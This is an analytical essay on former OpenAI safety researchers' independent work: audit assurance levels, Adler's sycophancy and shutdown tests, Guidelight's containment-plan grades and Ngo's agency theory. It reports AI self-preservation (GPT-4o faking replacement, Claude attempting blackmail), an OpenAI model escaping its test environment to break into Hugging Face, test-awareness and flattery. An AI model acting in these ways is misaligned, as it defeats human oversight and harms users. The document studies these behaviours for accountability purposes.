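Suppose a lab says it never releases a model without its safety team's approval. At AAL-1, auditors would read the policy and ask senior staff who reports to whom. At AAL-2, they would check the records of a particular release and ask people in different teams what happened. At AAL-3, they would watch release decisions as the lab made them. At AAL-4, they would assume the lab might be forging the records and look for evidence of it.

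The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It counts METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first AAL-1 audits. It estimates that AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026 and that, if heavy investment starts soon, AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027. AAL-4 is meant to be strong enough to verify a treaty, for example between the US and China.

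The paper's cost estimates carry "very high uncertainty," but they help explain why AVERI doesn't plan to do the auditing itself. Its target budget was about $6.5 million a year, and a single AAL-3 audit could use up much of that.

### Checking claims without exposing secrets

Companies often have the best reasons to hide the information auditors need most. Rivals or hostile governments could use a lab's weights and training methods, and criminals could use a detailed account of how its safeguards fail. But if auditors can't publish their evidence, outsiders have to trust the auditors instead of the company.

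Brundage and colleagues borrow methods from other industries for protecting a company's confidential information during an audit. Auditors can work at the company's offices or on laptops that the company issues and monitors. In mergers, buyers sometimes use a "clean team", whose members see a rival's confidential data but stay out of decisions where knowing it would create a conflict. Auditors could also divide the work so that nobody sees everything. They could then publish a summary and give the full report to the company's board and sometimes to a regulator.

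The tests also have to be kept secret from the company, which could otherwise train its next model to pass them. The paper therefore calls for secure testing environments in which neither side sees more than it should. OpenMined, a privacy software project, has tried this with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, using Nvidia chips with isolated areas that keep data private during processing. So far this has only worked with small systems that the public doesn't use.

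Some tools could let auditors confirm a fact without revealing the underlying information. Sean McGregor of AVERI published BenchRisk, which rates the quality of tests for measuring AI. An auditor could run it on a lab's internal tests and report whether they are sound without publishing them. Auditors could also compare statistical "signatures" of a model's outputs to check that the model they tested is the one customers use.

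Hidden training runs are harder to find. The main proposal is compute accounting, or tracking what a company does with all its computing power. If records account for 95 percent of a company's chip time, a secret training run has to fit into the other 5 percent, which may be too little for a dangerous model. But a dishonest company could record secret training as something harmless, so the higher levels call for cryptographic records of what the chips did, and AAL-4 also calls for hardware inspections. Much of this technology isn't ready.

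If a company refuses access without a good reason, the authors want auditors to draw negative conclusions from the refusal, as financial auditors do.

None of this helps if the auditors aren't independent. Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, compares AI auditors with the agencies that gave top ratings to bad mortgage investments before the 2008 crash. Banks paid the agencies and could go to a competitor if they didn't like a rating. Scholl is criticizing a proposal by Fathom, under which AI companies would opt in to checks by government-licensed verifiers, but his objection also applies to AVERI's plan wherever a lab chooses and pays its own auditor. An assemblymember behind California's two new laws on AI evaluators has raised the same concern about the evaluators' contracts with AI companies, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are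 supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

Brundage and colleagues anticipate much of this. They want auditors to disclose their financial ties, and rules that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. They would require someone other than the audited company to pay for audits at AAL-3 and above. They also want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that can withdraw accreditation, modelled on the body the US created after the Enron accounting scandal. These are sensible answers to Scholl, but the strictest ones apply only to levels that nobody can carry out yet, so his criticism is still largely right about the audits that are possible today.

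The paper also proposes a cooling-off period for people who move between AI companies and auditors in either direction. Former lab staff have some of the most useful experience for auditing, but they would have to wait before using it.

### Since the launch

Brundage promised more publications within weeks of the launch, along with the pilot audits. AVERI doesn't seem to have announced a completed pilot, although the paper's estimated date for AAL-2 has passed. Secure access takes a long time to negotiate, so the delay is only weak evidence that the idea doesn't work.

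Brundage has continued to argue publicly for independent AI auditing. In *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors, with Miles Brundage* (April 2026), he and Rozenshtein discussed weaknesses in California's and New York's AI laws and why auditors should examine companies as well as individual models. Interest in auditing has grown much faster than the ability to do it. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

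### From six topics to one

AVERI grew out of regulation, the second topic on Brundage's original list, and mostly out of the few sentences there about proving safety without giving away secrets. The auditing paper also draws on two other topics from the list. Its compute accounting came from compute governance, and AAL-4, which is meant to let rival countries check each other, came from part of his "grand strategy" topic. He continued working on beneficial uses through IFP, and his interest in forecasting led to the bet. He gave the least attention to economic effects.

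Brundage had already proposed outside auditing of AI developers in a paper with many coauthors, and he describes AVERI as the culmination of 14 years of work on AI policy. Few readers would have trusted an OpenAI employee on how outsiders should audit the company, though OpenAI might well have let him write about it.

Leaving also let him publish short pieces quickly. The bet appeared about two months after he left, and both essays on the EU law were out by early 2025. The auditing paper came almost fifteen months after he left, after he had found cofounders, money and dozens of coauthors.

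Brundage always planned to work alone only until he started a nonprofit. In that time he tried several topics, dropped some and found people to work with. His record is therefore good evidence of how a former lab employee can use a year of freedom to prepare an institution, but much weaker evidence that someone can do this work alone for long.

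## What have the others produced without a lab's models and data?

Steven Adler had been writing his newsletter for at least nine months by January 2026, when Kahn reported the launch of Brundage's institute. He tests released models and checks what companies and politicians claim about AI. Richard Ngo had by then published essays, theory and a book of stories. He writes mainly about what an agent is and about the politics of AI, so he needs much less from a lab.

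### What an outsider can reach

Anyone with a credit card can send questions to a released model through its API, repeat them hundreds of times and count the answers. A small test may cost only a few dollars. Outsiders can also read the system cards and safety frameworks that companies publish. Some developers release a model's weights, so researchers can run it on their own computers, study its internal workings and retrain it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't release the weights of their best models.

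AI labs don't share their training data, unreleased models, or records of internal use and most incidents. Independent researchers also can't train large models, because that costs far more than any solo grant. As a result, they can seldom explain why a model misbehaves, though they can often show that it does.

The flattery problem that Adler tested in May 2025 is a good example. OpenAI had changed several things at once before ChatGPT began to flatter its users. According to Willison (2025), a developer who follows these systems closely, the company had apparently trained the model in a new way, using people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also found that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the flattery worse. Only OpenAI could retrain the model without one of these changes to see what effect it had.

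A company can also change or withdraw a model, after which nobody outside the company can repeat an experiment on the old version.

Independent researchers can partly work around these limits. API credits pay for tests, but only on the models the company makes available. A co-author at a lab can run an experiment on internal data and report the result, but the lab then reviews the paper, and such review was one of Brundage's reasons for leaving. Mentoring gives a solo researcher help with the work but no additional access. Adler has mentored at MATS, where he can supply a question and his knowledge of how labs test models while a junior researcher does the weeks of work.

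Adler's team at OpenAI released many of its evaluations as open-source code, as MATS notes, so he and everyone else can still run them. Public websites are another source of data. Adler once asked on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with AI safety researchers, how to download all the posts that its moderators had rejected. He later posted a working query for others to copy.

### Testing whether ChatGPT still flattered people

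In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and users complained that it had become too agreeable. The company reversed the update the following week and said it was testing new fixes, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear is usually called sycophancy. Fortune (2025) reported that it can reinforce false beliefs about health or money and lead a model to give different answers when people word the same question differently. Adler pointed out to Fortune that the behaviour went against OpenAI's own published goals for its models.

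A week later, Adler tested the repaired version of ChatGPT. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, he wrote that OpenAI had not run the right tests and "definitely should have had tests for sycophancy". His years of testing models at the company also led him to ask what such tests would have shown and whether the reversal had really solved the problem.

Researchers usually measure sycophancy by asking the same question with and without a hint of the user's opinion. Suppose a model agrees with a claim in 50 of 100 neutral conversations, and in 80 of 100 when the user first says that they believe it. The 30-point difference measures flattery. If an attempted fix lowers the 80 to 20, the user's opinion is still influencing the answer, but in the opposite direction. A good fix would lower it to about 50.

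In the subtitle of his post, Adler called his results "extremely weird" and concluded that we are "a long way from making AI behave". Because he tested a version of ChatGPT that OpenAI had already repaired, his results support a stronger conclusion than one afternoon's complaint would. But he tested only one model in one week, while OpenAI was still working on other fixes, so the results can't settle how hard it is to prevent flattery in general.

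OpenAI's own account supports Adler's complaint about testing. The company admitted that its evaluations of the update, especially of the model's behaviour, had generally looked good before release. Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests, which compare how users react to two versions, overrule the warning from "vibe checks", the informal impressions of people who had tried the model. The evaluations and A/B tests had measured the wrong things.

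Outsiders could discover that ChatGPT flattered people by using it, but they learned about the vibe checks only because OpenAI chose to publish an account of its mistake. Adler knew from experience what a lab's testing normally covers, so he could guess where the gap was before OpenAI explained it.

### Testing whether ChatGPT would avoid being replaced

Adler's June 2025 experiment got more press. *ChatGPT will avoid being shut down in some life-threatening scenarios* (Zeff, 2025) describes how Adler asked GPT-4o to play "ScubaGPT", software that divers rely on for their safety. The model then had to choose between letting safer software replace it and only pretending to have been replaced. Adler wrote similar scenarios about software that monitors diabetics' blood sugar, flies a plane or helps plan a battle.

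GPT-4o kept itself running 72 percent of the time in the worst scenario and 18 percent of the time in the mildest, according to Zeff's report for TechCrunch. Audacy's *ChatGPT could self preserve even at the risk of it's user* quotes Adler's fair summary, in which he begins by saying that in some simulations the model is "willing to shut itself down as you'd hope".

The gap between 18 and 72 percent is too large to be luck. With 100 runs of each scenario, for example, chance would typically move either figure by less than 10 points. A stable wish to survive shouldn't depend so much on the details of the scenario, so it is hard to say that GPT-4o has one. The result is better evidence that the model's choices in dangerous situations are unreliable, which would be a good reason not to let it control a diver's air supply.

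A sceptic could also say that GPT-4o was just good at role-play. Adler gave it a character and a threat, and in many stories threatened machines resist, so the model may have continued the story in the most natural way. This objection matters if the question is what the model "wants". It matters less for safety, because companies that build products on these models also begin by giving the model a role. If a diving company gave GPT-4o a role like this one, the role-play would be the product's actual behaviour.

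Adler himself raised the most difficult problem. When he showed ChatGPT the ScubaGPT scenario and asked about it, the model could tell that it was probably a test. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, it would behave worse in real use than Adler's results suggest, but if it treats an obvious test as a game, it might behave better. The experiment can't show which is true. Recognising a test when asked is also different from noticing it unprompted while making the choice.

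Eastgate Software, a vendor that summarised the TechCrunch report, adds that OpenAI's more advanced o3 model didn't show the same behaviour. It suggests the likely reason was deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about OpenAI's safety rules before it answers. This is plausible, but o3 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways, and outsiders can't test the explanation by training a version of o3 without deliberative alignment. OpenAI declined to comment. Adler recommended better monitoring and stricter testing before release.

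Anthropic had reported something similar about its own model a month earlier. In one test, Claude tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. Anthropic could test its model before the public had it and could have delayed the release if the results had been bad enough. Adler could only test GPT-4o once millions of people were using it. But he decided which results to publish and didn't need OpenAI's approval.

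### Checking claims and arguing for rules

These two experiments were a small part of Adler's output. His newsletter's archive lists twelve posts between April 4 and August 12, 2025, and most of the other posts make policy arguments.

Several of these posts develop the point he made when he announced his departure, that a careful lab loses ground to a careless one. On April 16 he proposed a minimum testing period for frontier AI. If one lab takes the eight weeks it needs to test a model properly and its rival spends two, the careful lab falls six weeks behind. If the law made both wait eight weeks, neither would fall behind by testing properly. Two weeks later he argued for minimum practices at every lab instead of relying on a "race to the top", the hope that good practice at one lab will push its rivals to copy it.

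A minimum testing period would be easy to enforce because regulators would only have to count days. But a lab could spend eight weeks running the wrong tests, as OpenAI's experience with sycophancy suggests. Labs in other countries could also ignore the rule. Adler addressed this last problem in May, arguing that competition between the US and China isn't really a race and that the better aim is to "contain and verify".

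His April 4 post probably draws more on his old job. In it, he argued that companies should monitor for signs of deception when they use their own models to help secure the systems those models run on. Few outsiders would have thought of that risk in early 2025, when most public discussion was about what customers could do with a model.

On July 1, Adler checked a claim by opponents of state regulation that more than 1,000 state AI bills threatened to hobble innovation. Congress had been debating a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop that same day. Adler found that 40 percent of the bills barely mentioned AI.

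This leaves about 600 bills, so his count shows that the claim was exaggerated, not that it was baseless. Whether a bill "barely mentions" AI is also partly a matter of judgment. But state bills are public, so opponents who doubted the 40 percent could read them and recount. The work took no lab experience, only reading the bills, which most people who quoted the figure had probably not done.

In a September 2025 episode of the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Frazier and Adler also discussed the state of AI testing and what regulators should know about it (Frazier and Adler, 2025). According to the transcript published by Lawfare, Adler said that people sometimes take AI safety to mean policing a chatbot's tone, which he called "a very watered down version of the problem that matters". He said much of it is companies protecting their brands to avoid offending customers or the government.

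The following month, Adler wrote an essay for The New York Times in response to Sam Altman. Altman had announced that OpenAI would allow erotica for verified adults from December 2025, and that the company had been able to reduce ChatGPT's serious mental health risks. In 2021, while Adler led product safety at OpenAI, his team found that many players of a text adventure game built on the company's models were using it for sexual role-play. OpenAI then banned erotica.

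Adler didn't object to erotica for adults in principle, but he wanted OpenAI to prove that it had dealt with the mental health problems and to report on them regularly. The day before his essay appeared, OpenAI had estimated that 0.15 percent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. With about 800 million users, that is around 1.2 million people a week. Adler welcomed the release of the figures but pointed out that OpenAI had given no earlier ones for comparison, so readers couldn't tell whether things were improving.

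On LessWrong, Adler also described a test from that period that used to be very helpful for finding "unhinged" behaviour. The tester starts a harmless story that happens to include an adult and a child, then counts how often the model turns it into something terrible. He thought models trained to refuse such requests had mostly stopped doing this.

### Guidelight AI Standards

By August 2026 Adler was chief scientist at Guidelight AI Standards, an organisation that promotes safe practices in frontier AI development. Joseph Kwon, a researcher who previously worked on AI governance, also works there on standards and assessments, according to MATS's *Joseph Kwon (Joe)*. The undated profile that calls Adler independent is therefore probably out of date, and he is better described as having helped to build an organisation, as Brundage did. Lawfare still introduced him as an independent researcher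 in September 2025, so the change happened after that.

Guidelight wrote a standard, Control, for how companies should keep their own AI systems under human control. In August 2026 it graded Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI on six priority practices from the standard. The practices include recording and monitoring what AI systems do inside the company, suspending work after a rise in suspicious behaviour, and letting independent parties check the safeguards.

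The practice that attracted the most attention was having a containment plan, a protocol written before an emergency for what to do when a model tries to escape human control. According to Inc. Russia, the plan should specify which permissions the company will revoke, who may keep working with the model and on what terms, and when to shut the system down completely. Adler said he was struck by how little the companies had published about this. He thought they needed to settle such questions in advance because people are likely to make bad decisions during an incident.

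OpenAI got the best grade, 3 out of 5, and Anthropic and Meta got the worst. According to Assodigitale's *Studio* (2026), an Italian account of TechCrunch's report, OpenAI did best because it had repeatedly paused or stopped work after safety incidents and had described what it would do before restarting. It still had no formal public plan for future incidents. Adler linked OpenAI's improved grade to the attack on Hugging Face, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to get round a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI then published more about how it isolates misbehaving models.

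So OpenAI came first partly because one of its models had done something very bad. This is a weakness of grading only what companies publish. A lab whose models have never escaped has had less reason to describe how it would respond to an escape, and a lab with a detailed secret plan scores no better than a lab with none. Assodigitale notes that the grades don't show that a company without public documents lacks internal measures.

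But a secret plan is much less useful to everyone else, because governments, customers and Hugging Face can't judge whether it would work or complain when the company ignores it. Companies can also improve their grades quickly by publishing what they already have, which is presumably what Guidelight wants. The grades are best read as a ranking of how much outsiders can verify, and would be misleading as a ranking of which lab is safest.

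Guidelight alone could not have forced the companies to answer, but its assessment gave a journalist a precise question to ask them, and their replies added information that the grades lacked. OpenAI said it had a process for restricting a model's permissions, pausing its work or taking it offline, and had used it. Google said the assessment didn't reflect all of its safety measures, but didn't answer when asked whether it had an unpublished containment plan. Meta declined to say whether it had one and pointed to its existing system for assessing risks.

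Anthropic's low grade surprised some observers because the company talks so much about safety. According to Guidelight, the risk report Anthropic published that August did not mention restricting deployment as part of such a plan. Companies may have legal reasons to stay vague. Lily Li, a privacy and AI lawyer, told TechCrunch that a company that breaks very specific public promises could be sued for false advertising. If she is right, there is a limit to what companies will voluntarily disclose, even under better public pressure.

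AVERI wants auditors to see confidential records, which is slow because each company has to agree. Guidelight can grade a lab from public evidence without its permission, which is faster but can't show whether the lab follows its own documents. Anyone who ranks a former employer first should also say whether they still own its shares. Using public evidence reduces the concern about bias, though, because a rival can point to a document that Guidelight missed.

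### Ngo's theory of agency

In March 2025 Ngo published the clearest statement of his new research, a LessWrong post called "Towards a scale-free theory of intelligent agency", which he presented as a rough sketch. In it he asks what an agent is, in a sense that would apply equally to part of a mind, a whole person, a company or a country. "Scale-free" means that the same principles should work at each of these sizes.

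Economists and AI researchers usually answer with expected utility theory. An agent has beliefs, which are probabilities, and goals, which are numbers called utilities attached to outcomes. For each action *a* it adds up the utility *u* of every possible outcome *o*, weighted by the probability of that outcome, and it picks the action with the highest total:

Expected utility of *a* = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × *u*(*o*)

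Ngo thinks this theory is badly suited to agents made of other agents. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a famous result about groups. Suppose every member maximises expected utility, the group does too, they all share the same probabilities, and the group is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are. Then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities:

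*U* = *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ

This leaves little room for compromise. Suppose Alice and Bob share 100 hours on a telescope, and each hour is worth the same to whoever gets it. If Alice's weight is 0.6 and Bob's is 0.4, the total is highest when Alice gets all 100 hours. If their weights are equal, every split is equally good, so the group has no reason to prefer 50 hours each to 100 hours for Bob. Most real groups would split the time. Members also have a reason to exaggerate how much they care, because stronger preferences count for more in the formula.

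The main rival Ngo considered is active inference, a theory from neuroscience that treats goals as a kind of prediction that the agent acts to make true. On this account, a thirsty person predicts that they will soon have had a drink and moves to fulfil that prediction. Ngo liked how the theory joins beliefs and goals, but thought it explained too little about how parts with conflicting goals would bargain with each other.

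In his alternative, "coalitional agency", an agent is a coalition of smaller agents with their own beliefs and goals. They make decisions through procedures that give each of them a reason to be honest. He suggested prediction markets for forming beliefs, auctions for choosing actions and votes for combining values. For example, a smaller agent that forecasts badly in a prediction market would lose its stake and so have less influence on the whole agent's beliefs.

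The theory matters for AI safety because researchers often imagine a dangerous AI as pursuing a single fixed goal as hard as it can. If capable minds are usually coalitions, their goals may shift as the balance between their parts changes, and making an AI safe might be more like designing a good constitution than writing down the right goal.

A well-known objection from defenders of expected utility is that an agent whose choices don't fit any set of utilities can sometimes be led through a series of trades, accepting each one, and end up with less than it started with. They argue that a sufficiently capable agent would notice this and change, so coalitions may be a stage that minds pass through before they behave like a single maximiser. Ngo's side can reply that an agent that remembers its earlier choices can refuse the last trade, and that nobody offers real agents an endless series of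 such trades. Neither argument has settled the matter.

Ngo's coalition also faces a mathematical obstacle. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that when there are at least three possible outcomes, every voting rule without a dictator gives someone, in some situations, a reason to vote dishonestly. Their theorem assumes that voters may have any preferences and that the rule uses no payments or chance. The coalition would therefore have to restrict what its members can want, let them pay each other, or tolerate some lying. Economists have studied all of these options, so the problem isn't fatal, but Ngo hasn't yet chosen between them in his sketch.

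Nothing in this work depends on a lab's models or data, and OpenAI probably wouldn't have stopped Ngo from doing it. His best-known paper, "The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective", dates from his time there, and a leading machine learning conference accepted it. Leaving mostly gave him time for a question with no obvious use to a company, and freedom to publish unfinished work on it.

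### Ngo's essays and stories

When he left OpenAI, Ngo wrote that the scale of AGI can amplify people's biases and tribalism. In much of his later writing, he tries to understand how this happens. In "Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking", also from March 2025, he argued that people worried about AI had paid too little attention to politics.

A month earlier he had reviewed three books together under the title "Power Lies Trembling". In the first, a study of military coups, the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that most soldiers want to be on the winning side, so each tries to guess what the others will do. Plotters therefore rush to seize the radio station, because if everyone hears that the coup has succeeded, it probably will. The second, by the economist Timur Kuran, explains why people hide unpopular opinions and why governments that look stable can fall within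 days, once enough people discover that others secretly agree with them. The third was *Fear and Trembling*, Søren Kierkegaard's book about faith, which bears on why anyone would act before knowing that others will follow.

The argument applies to lab staff, though they risk much less than soldiers. An employee who thinks their company is reckless may stay quiet because everyone else does. This might be part of why resignations sometimes come in clusters, though the breakup of one team is a simpler explanation for the OpenAI departures of late 2024.

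In August 2025 Ngo wrote about "underdog bias", people's tendency to see their own side as weaker than its opponents. Both sides of a conflict can honestly believe they are the weaker one, and each then feels justified in using tactics that frighten the other. Arguments about AI regulation seem to fit this pattern. Safety advocates see themselves as a few nonprofits against the richest companies in the world, while some people in the industry see a well-funded movement that has captured politicians.

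His stories are part of the same work. The title story of *The Gentle Romance*, his December 2025 collection, is about a man who grows closer to his AI assistants over the decades, as the boundary between them matters less and less. A story can make readers imagine such a future much more vividly than a forecast can. But it gives them no way to judge how likely that future is, so it shouldn't change their estimates much.

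### Which kinds of work need inside experience?

Some of Adler's and Ngo's outputs draw more on their years at OpenAI than others. The table compares the outputs by how much inside experience helps and how someone else could find a mistake.

| Kind of work | Examples | What inside experience adds | How others can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of released models | Adler on flattery and on shutdown | Knowledge of which tests labs run and which they skip | Run the same test, as long as the model is available |
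| Reviews of public documents | Adler on state bills; Guidelight's grades | Nothing for the bills; for the grades, some idea of what labs could publish | Read the same documents |
| Policy arguments | Adler on minimum testing periods | A sense of how competition changes a lab's schedule | Argue with the reasoning; compare it with what labs do |
| Theory | Ngo on coalitional agency | Very little | Look for proofs and counterexamples |
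| Commentary and memoir | Adler on erotica | Almost everything | Compare it with other witnesses; most records are private |

The work that depends most on inside experience is the hardest to check. Readers of the Times essay had to trust Adler about what his team found in 2021, though OpenAI could have contradicted him if he had got it badly wrong. Anyone can check the count of state bills, but a law student could have done it just as well. Model tests probably best combine inside experience with results that are easy to check, because experience helps former staff choose the test and the result doesn't depend on their reputation.

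Inside experience also goes out of date, and careful former staff acknowledge this. On LessWrong, Adler wrote that user data had always been less useful to a lab than it seemed it would be, but added that this "might have changed over time though". He also corrected someone's impression of when labs test for safety, saying that some companies run some of these evaluations during training and sometimes run fuller sets on nearly finished versions, though he didn't think this was enough. This is useful information that almost no outsider could supply, but readers can't check it, he named no company, and he left his lab in 2024.

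### Who catches the mistakes?

Lab researchers usually show a draft to colleagues who know the subject and can rerun the code. Publication review adds another reader, though it isn't meant to catch errors. People who work alone have to find their own readers, and some of the most important checks happen after publication.

Adler has handled one such correction well. In a discussion of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book that argues that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, he commented that Boaz, who had written a post about the book, had misdescribed one of its analogies. The book compares AI development to climbing a ladder that explodes at some rung. Adler said the explosion came at an unknown rung, not at the top. Boaz disagreed, and Adler added a note to his comment saying that it was "wrong as written", but he kept the point that climbers don't know where the top is.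 Boaz is apparently Boaz Barak, who works on safety at OpenAI. If so, a lab employee did some of the checking that Adler's colleagues would once have done privately.

Such exchanges work best when the evidence is public, as it was with a book. If Adler made a mistake about OpenAI's internal testing, the people who knew the facts might not be allowed to correct him. Companies can correct errors that make them look bad, but they have little reason to correct errors in their favour.

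Researchers who run experiments alone can also choose which results to show. A researcher who writes 20 shutdown scenarios and reports the three worst will produce an alarming article in which every sentence is true. Adler avoided the crudest form of this by reporting that GPT-4o often let itself be replaced. The best protection is to decide how to score the answers before collecting them, and to publish every prompt, the number of runs and the results that didn't fit. Researchers who publish in a newsletter can do all of this, but they don't have to.

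In April 2025, Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project and the blogger Scott Alexander published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario about the arrival of superintelligence. Adler later wrote about an afternoon he spent playing a rogue AI in the group's crisis simulation. A motivated critic on a forum can be as demanding as a peer reviewer. In June 2025, a physicist who writes as titotal published a long attack on the mathematics behind the scenario's forecast.

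One of his objections concerned a version of the model in which AI systems keep doubling the length of the tasks they can do, and each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes *T* months, all the later ones together take a finite time:

*T* + 0.9*T* + 0.81*T* + … = 10*T*

If the first doubling of task length took 4.5 months, for instance, AI would be able to do infinitely long tasks after 45 months, whether it started with tasks of one minute or one day. The forecast therefore depended mostly on the assumed shape of the curve, and much less on data about current systems. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, replied in detail, accepted some of the criticisms and changed the model, all within weeks, which few journals would have managed.

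*AI 2027* got that kind of attention because it was famous, which is unusual. Most posts by solo researchers receive a few comments, often from people who already share the author's worries. Readers of LessWrong are more likely to challenge a weak argument about probability than the assumption that superintelligence is coming soon. Adler's piece in the Times reached a much more varied audience, and the newspaper's editors checked it before it ran, but a short essay has no room for the evidence a sceptical specialist would want.

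Ngo's theory of coalitional agency is probably the least checked of all this work. Model tests can fail to replicate, and companies have every reason to dispute a bad grade. But Ngo's theory makes no prediction that an experiment could easily contradict, and mathematicians have nothing precise to refute until he states it formally. This is normal for a theory in its first year or two, but no employer, student or reviewer is waiting for the finished version, so Ngo will write it only if he stays interested.

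## What kept them from returning to a company or joining an existing nonprofit?

Of the four who left OpenAI in late 2024, only Ngo still works alone. Brundage runs an institute, Adler is chief scientist at a standards organisation, and Campbell took a job at an existing nonprofit. None of the four went back to a lab, and their reasons for that are easier to document than their reasons for choosing one kind of outside work over another.

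### Where they went

The table includes several people who left OpenAI for other companies, because their choices are the natural comparison.

| Route | People | Where they went |
|---|---|---|
| Still working alone | Richard Ngo | Essays, theory and fiction |
| Founded or helped to build an organisation | Miles Brundage, Steven Adler, Daniel Kokotajlo | AVERI, Guidelight AI Standards, AI Futures Project |
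| Joined an existing nonprofit | Rosie Campbell | Eleos AI Research |
| Moved to another lab | Jan Leike, John Schulman, Andrea Vallone | Anthropic |
| Founded a new lab | Ilya Sutskever, Lilian Weng | Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab |
| Not documented | Mrinank Sharma, Joshua Achiam, David Robinson | |

Adler may have joined an existing organisation, because his title doesn't show whether he helped found Guidelight or arrived later. Campbell clearly joined one, Eleos, and had worked at two similar places before OpenAI, according to MATS. She was head of safety-critical AI at the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings companies and civil society groups together, and assistant director of a research centre on safe AI at UC Berkeley.

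Nobody in the table spent time as an independent researcher and then returned to a lab. The table would include few people who went back even if that were common, because someone who leaves one lab and starts at another within weeks never becomes an independent researcher. Dean Ball, who had never worked at a lab, did give up full-time independent writing to join OpenAI.

### The people who changed labs

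People have been moving from OpenAI to Anthropic for safety reasons since Anthropic began. In *OpenAI's Identity Crisis*, a May 2025 episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Adler recalled joining OpenAI in December 2020, when it had about 180 employees. Within a week or so, his manager, Mira Murati, told him that a group was leaving to found Anthropic. Others left over the next two or three months, often to join them, while Paul Christiano left to start the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. Adler understood that the group objected less to selling AI than to OpenAI selling it before it was ready, though he cautioned that he had heard this secondhand.

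Leike took the same route in May 2024. About two weeks after publicly accusing OpenAI of neglecting safety, he announced that he was joining Anthropic to continue the "superalignment mission". His new team would study how people can supervise AI systems whose work they can't fully check, whether a weaker supervisor can train a stronger model well, and how to automate alignment research. All three topics need powerful models and a lot of computing power, and Leike had complained that his team at OpenAI struggled to get enough computing power.

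Schulman, who had taken over alignment research at OpenAI after Leike left, moved to Anthropic that August. He said he wanted to focus on alignment and do more hands-on technical work, and that OpenAI had supported such research. He left Anthropic after about six months. Vallone, who had led OpenAI's research on how ChatGPT should respond to people in emotional distress, joined Anthropic in January 2026, according to press reports. She said she looked forward to continuing her research there.

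In these announcements, all three described the research they wanted to do, and none mentioned the freedom to publish, which mattered so much to Brundage. This is only a handful of cases, but the difference makes sense. Vallone can change how a model treats distressed users only if she works for a company that trains models, while Brundage needs readers of his proposals for regulating AI to trust him, and a lab can't give him that trust.

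The people who founded new labs wanted even more control. Sutskever, who had led Superalignment with Leike, set up Safe Superintelligence with two co-founders a month after leaving OpenAI. Its only goal was to develop superintelligence safely, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI founder Sutskever sets up new AI company devoted to "safe superintelligence"*. Murati founded Thinking Machines Lab, and Goldman (2025), in *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati finally unveils her Thinking Machines Lab startup*, described its leadership team as "stacked with former OpenAI colleagues". One of them was Weng, OpenAI's former vice president for research and safety.

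### Freedom to speak

The best-documented barriers to returning to a company are publication review and outsiders' suspicion of industry. Brundage named both among his reasons for leaving OpenAI, and both would apply at any other lab.

Adler described another limit, one that no publication policy would mention. A lab may agree with a proposal but stay quiet because supporting it first would hurt its business. His example was export controls on advanced chips. Labs depend on Nvidia's goodwill for future chips, and a lab that publicly called for tighter controls could expect to lose some of it. So could a lab that privately suggested a joint statement to its rivals, because a rival might tell Nvidia. Adler said the example wasn't specific to OpenAI and that some companies might already have spoken up. Anthropic did so in 2025 and Nvidia publicly criticised it, so Adler was right that there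 are consequences, but a lab can evidently withstand them. A researcher at a lab who wants to argue for such a policy has to hope that the employer has already decided to support it.

The main attraction of going back would be access to inside information, but Adler's account suggests that employees have less of it than outsiders imagine. He told podcast host Labenz that information at OpenAI had become more siloed. Even while he worked on AGI readiness, he sometimes couldn't tell which models were coming or what they would be able to do. He also found it harder to be candid with colleagues as the company grew, and an earlier way to raise concerns with them anonymously had disappeared. He conceded that information controls had been crude at first but had since become more precise.

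Adler didn't give any of this as a reason for staying away. The idea that it makes a lab job less attractive to him is an inference, and his knowledge of OpenAI stops in late 2024. But if he is right, someone in his old job would give up the freedom to publish and get only a partial view of what the company is doing in return.

Going back has also become harder for Brundage since he left. AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). By August 2026 AVERI had helped with an audit involving Google DeepMind, though it isn't clear whether this was one of its promised pilots. When someone on X asked whether the company had paid, Brundage replied that AVERI "didn't take any compensation for this work". He was fairly open to different ways of funding audits on a larger scale, and suggested pooled industry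 money or a rule that companies can pay for auditors but not select them. He was most confident that auditors need an explicit funding policy, because otherwise they drift towards taking money from the companies they audit, as he thinks happened in financial auditing.

Someone who has spent two years making that argument could hardly accept a salary from a lab without damaging it. Accepting one would have been much easier in 2024. Independence may therefore partly reinforce itself, since people who build a reputation on it have more to lose by giving it up. None of them seems to have said this about themselves, and Ball's move to OpenAI shows that a writer with a public reputation can decide that influence inside a lab is worth the loss of independence.

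### Adding to the race

Adler's views come closest to supporting the idea that people who fear a race between labs refuse to work for those labs. He said on the podcast that when another company allowed some use of its model without a particular safeguard, OpenAI gave this meaningful weight in deciding whether to allow it too. A conscientious employee at one lab can't stop this kind of competition.

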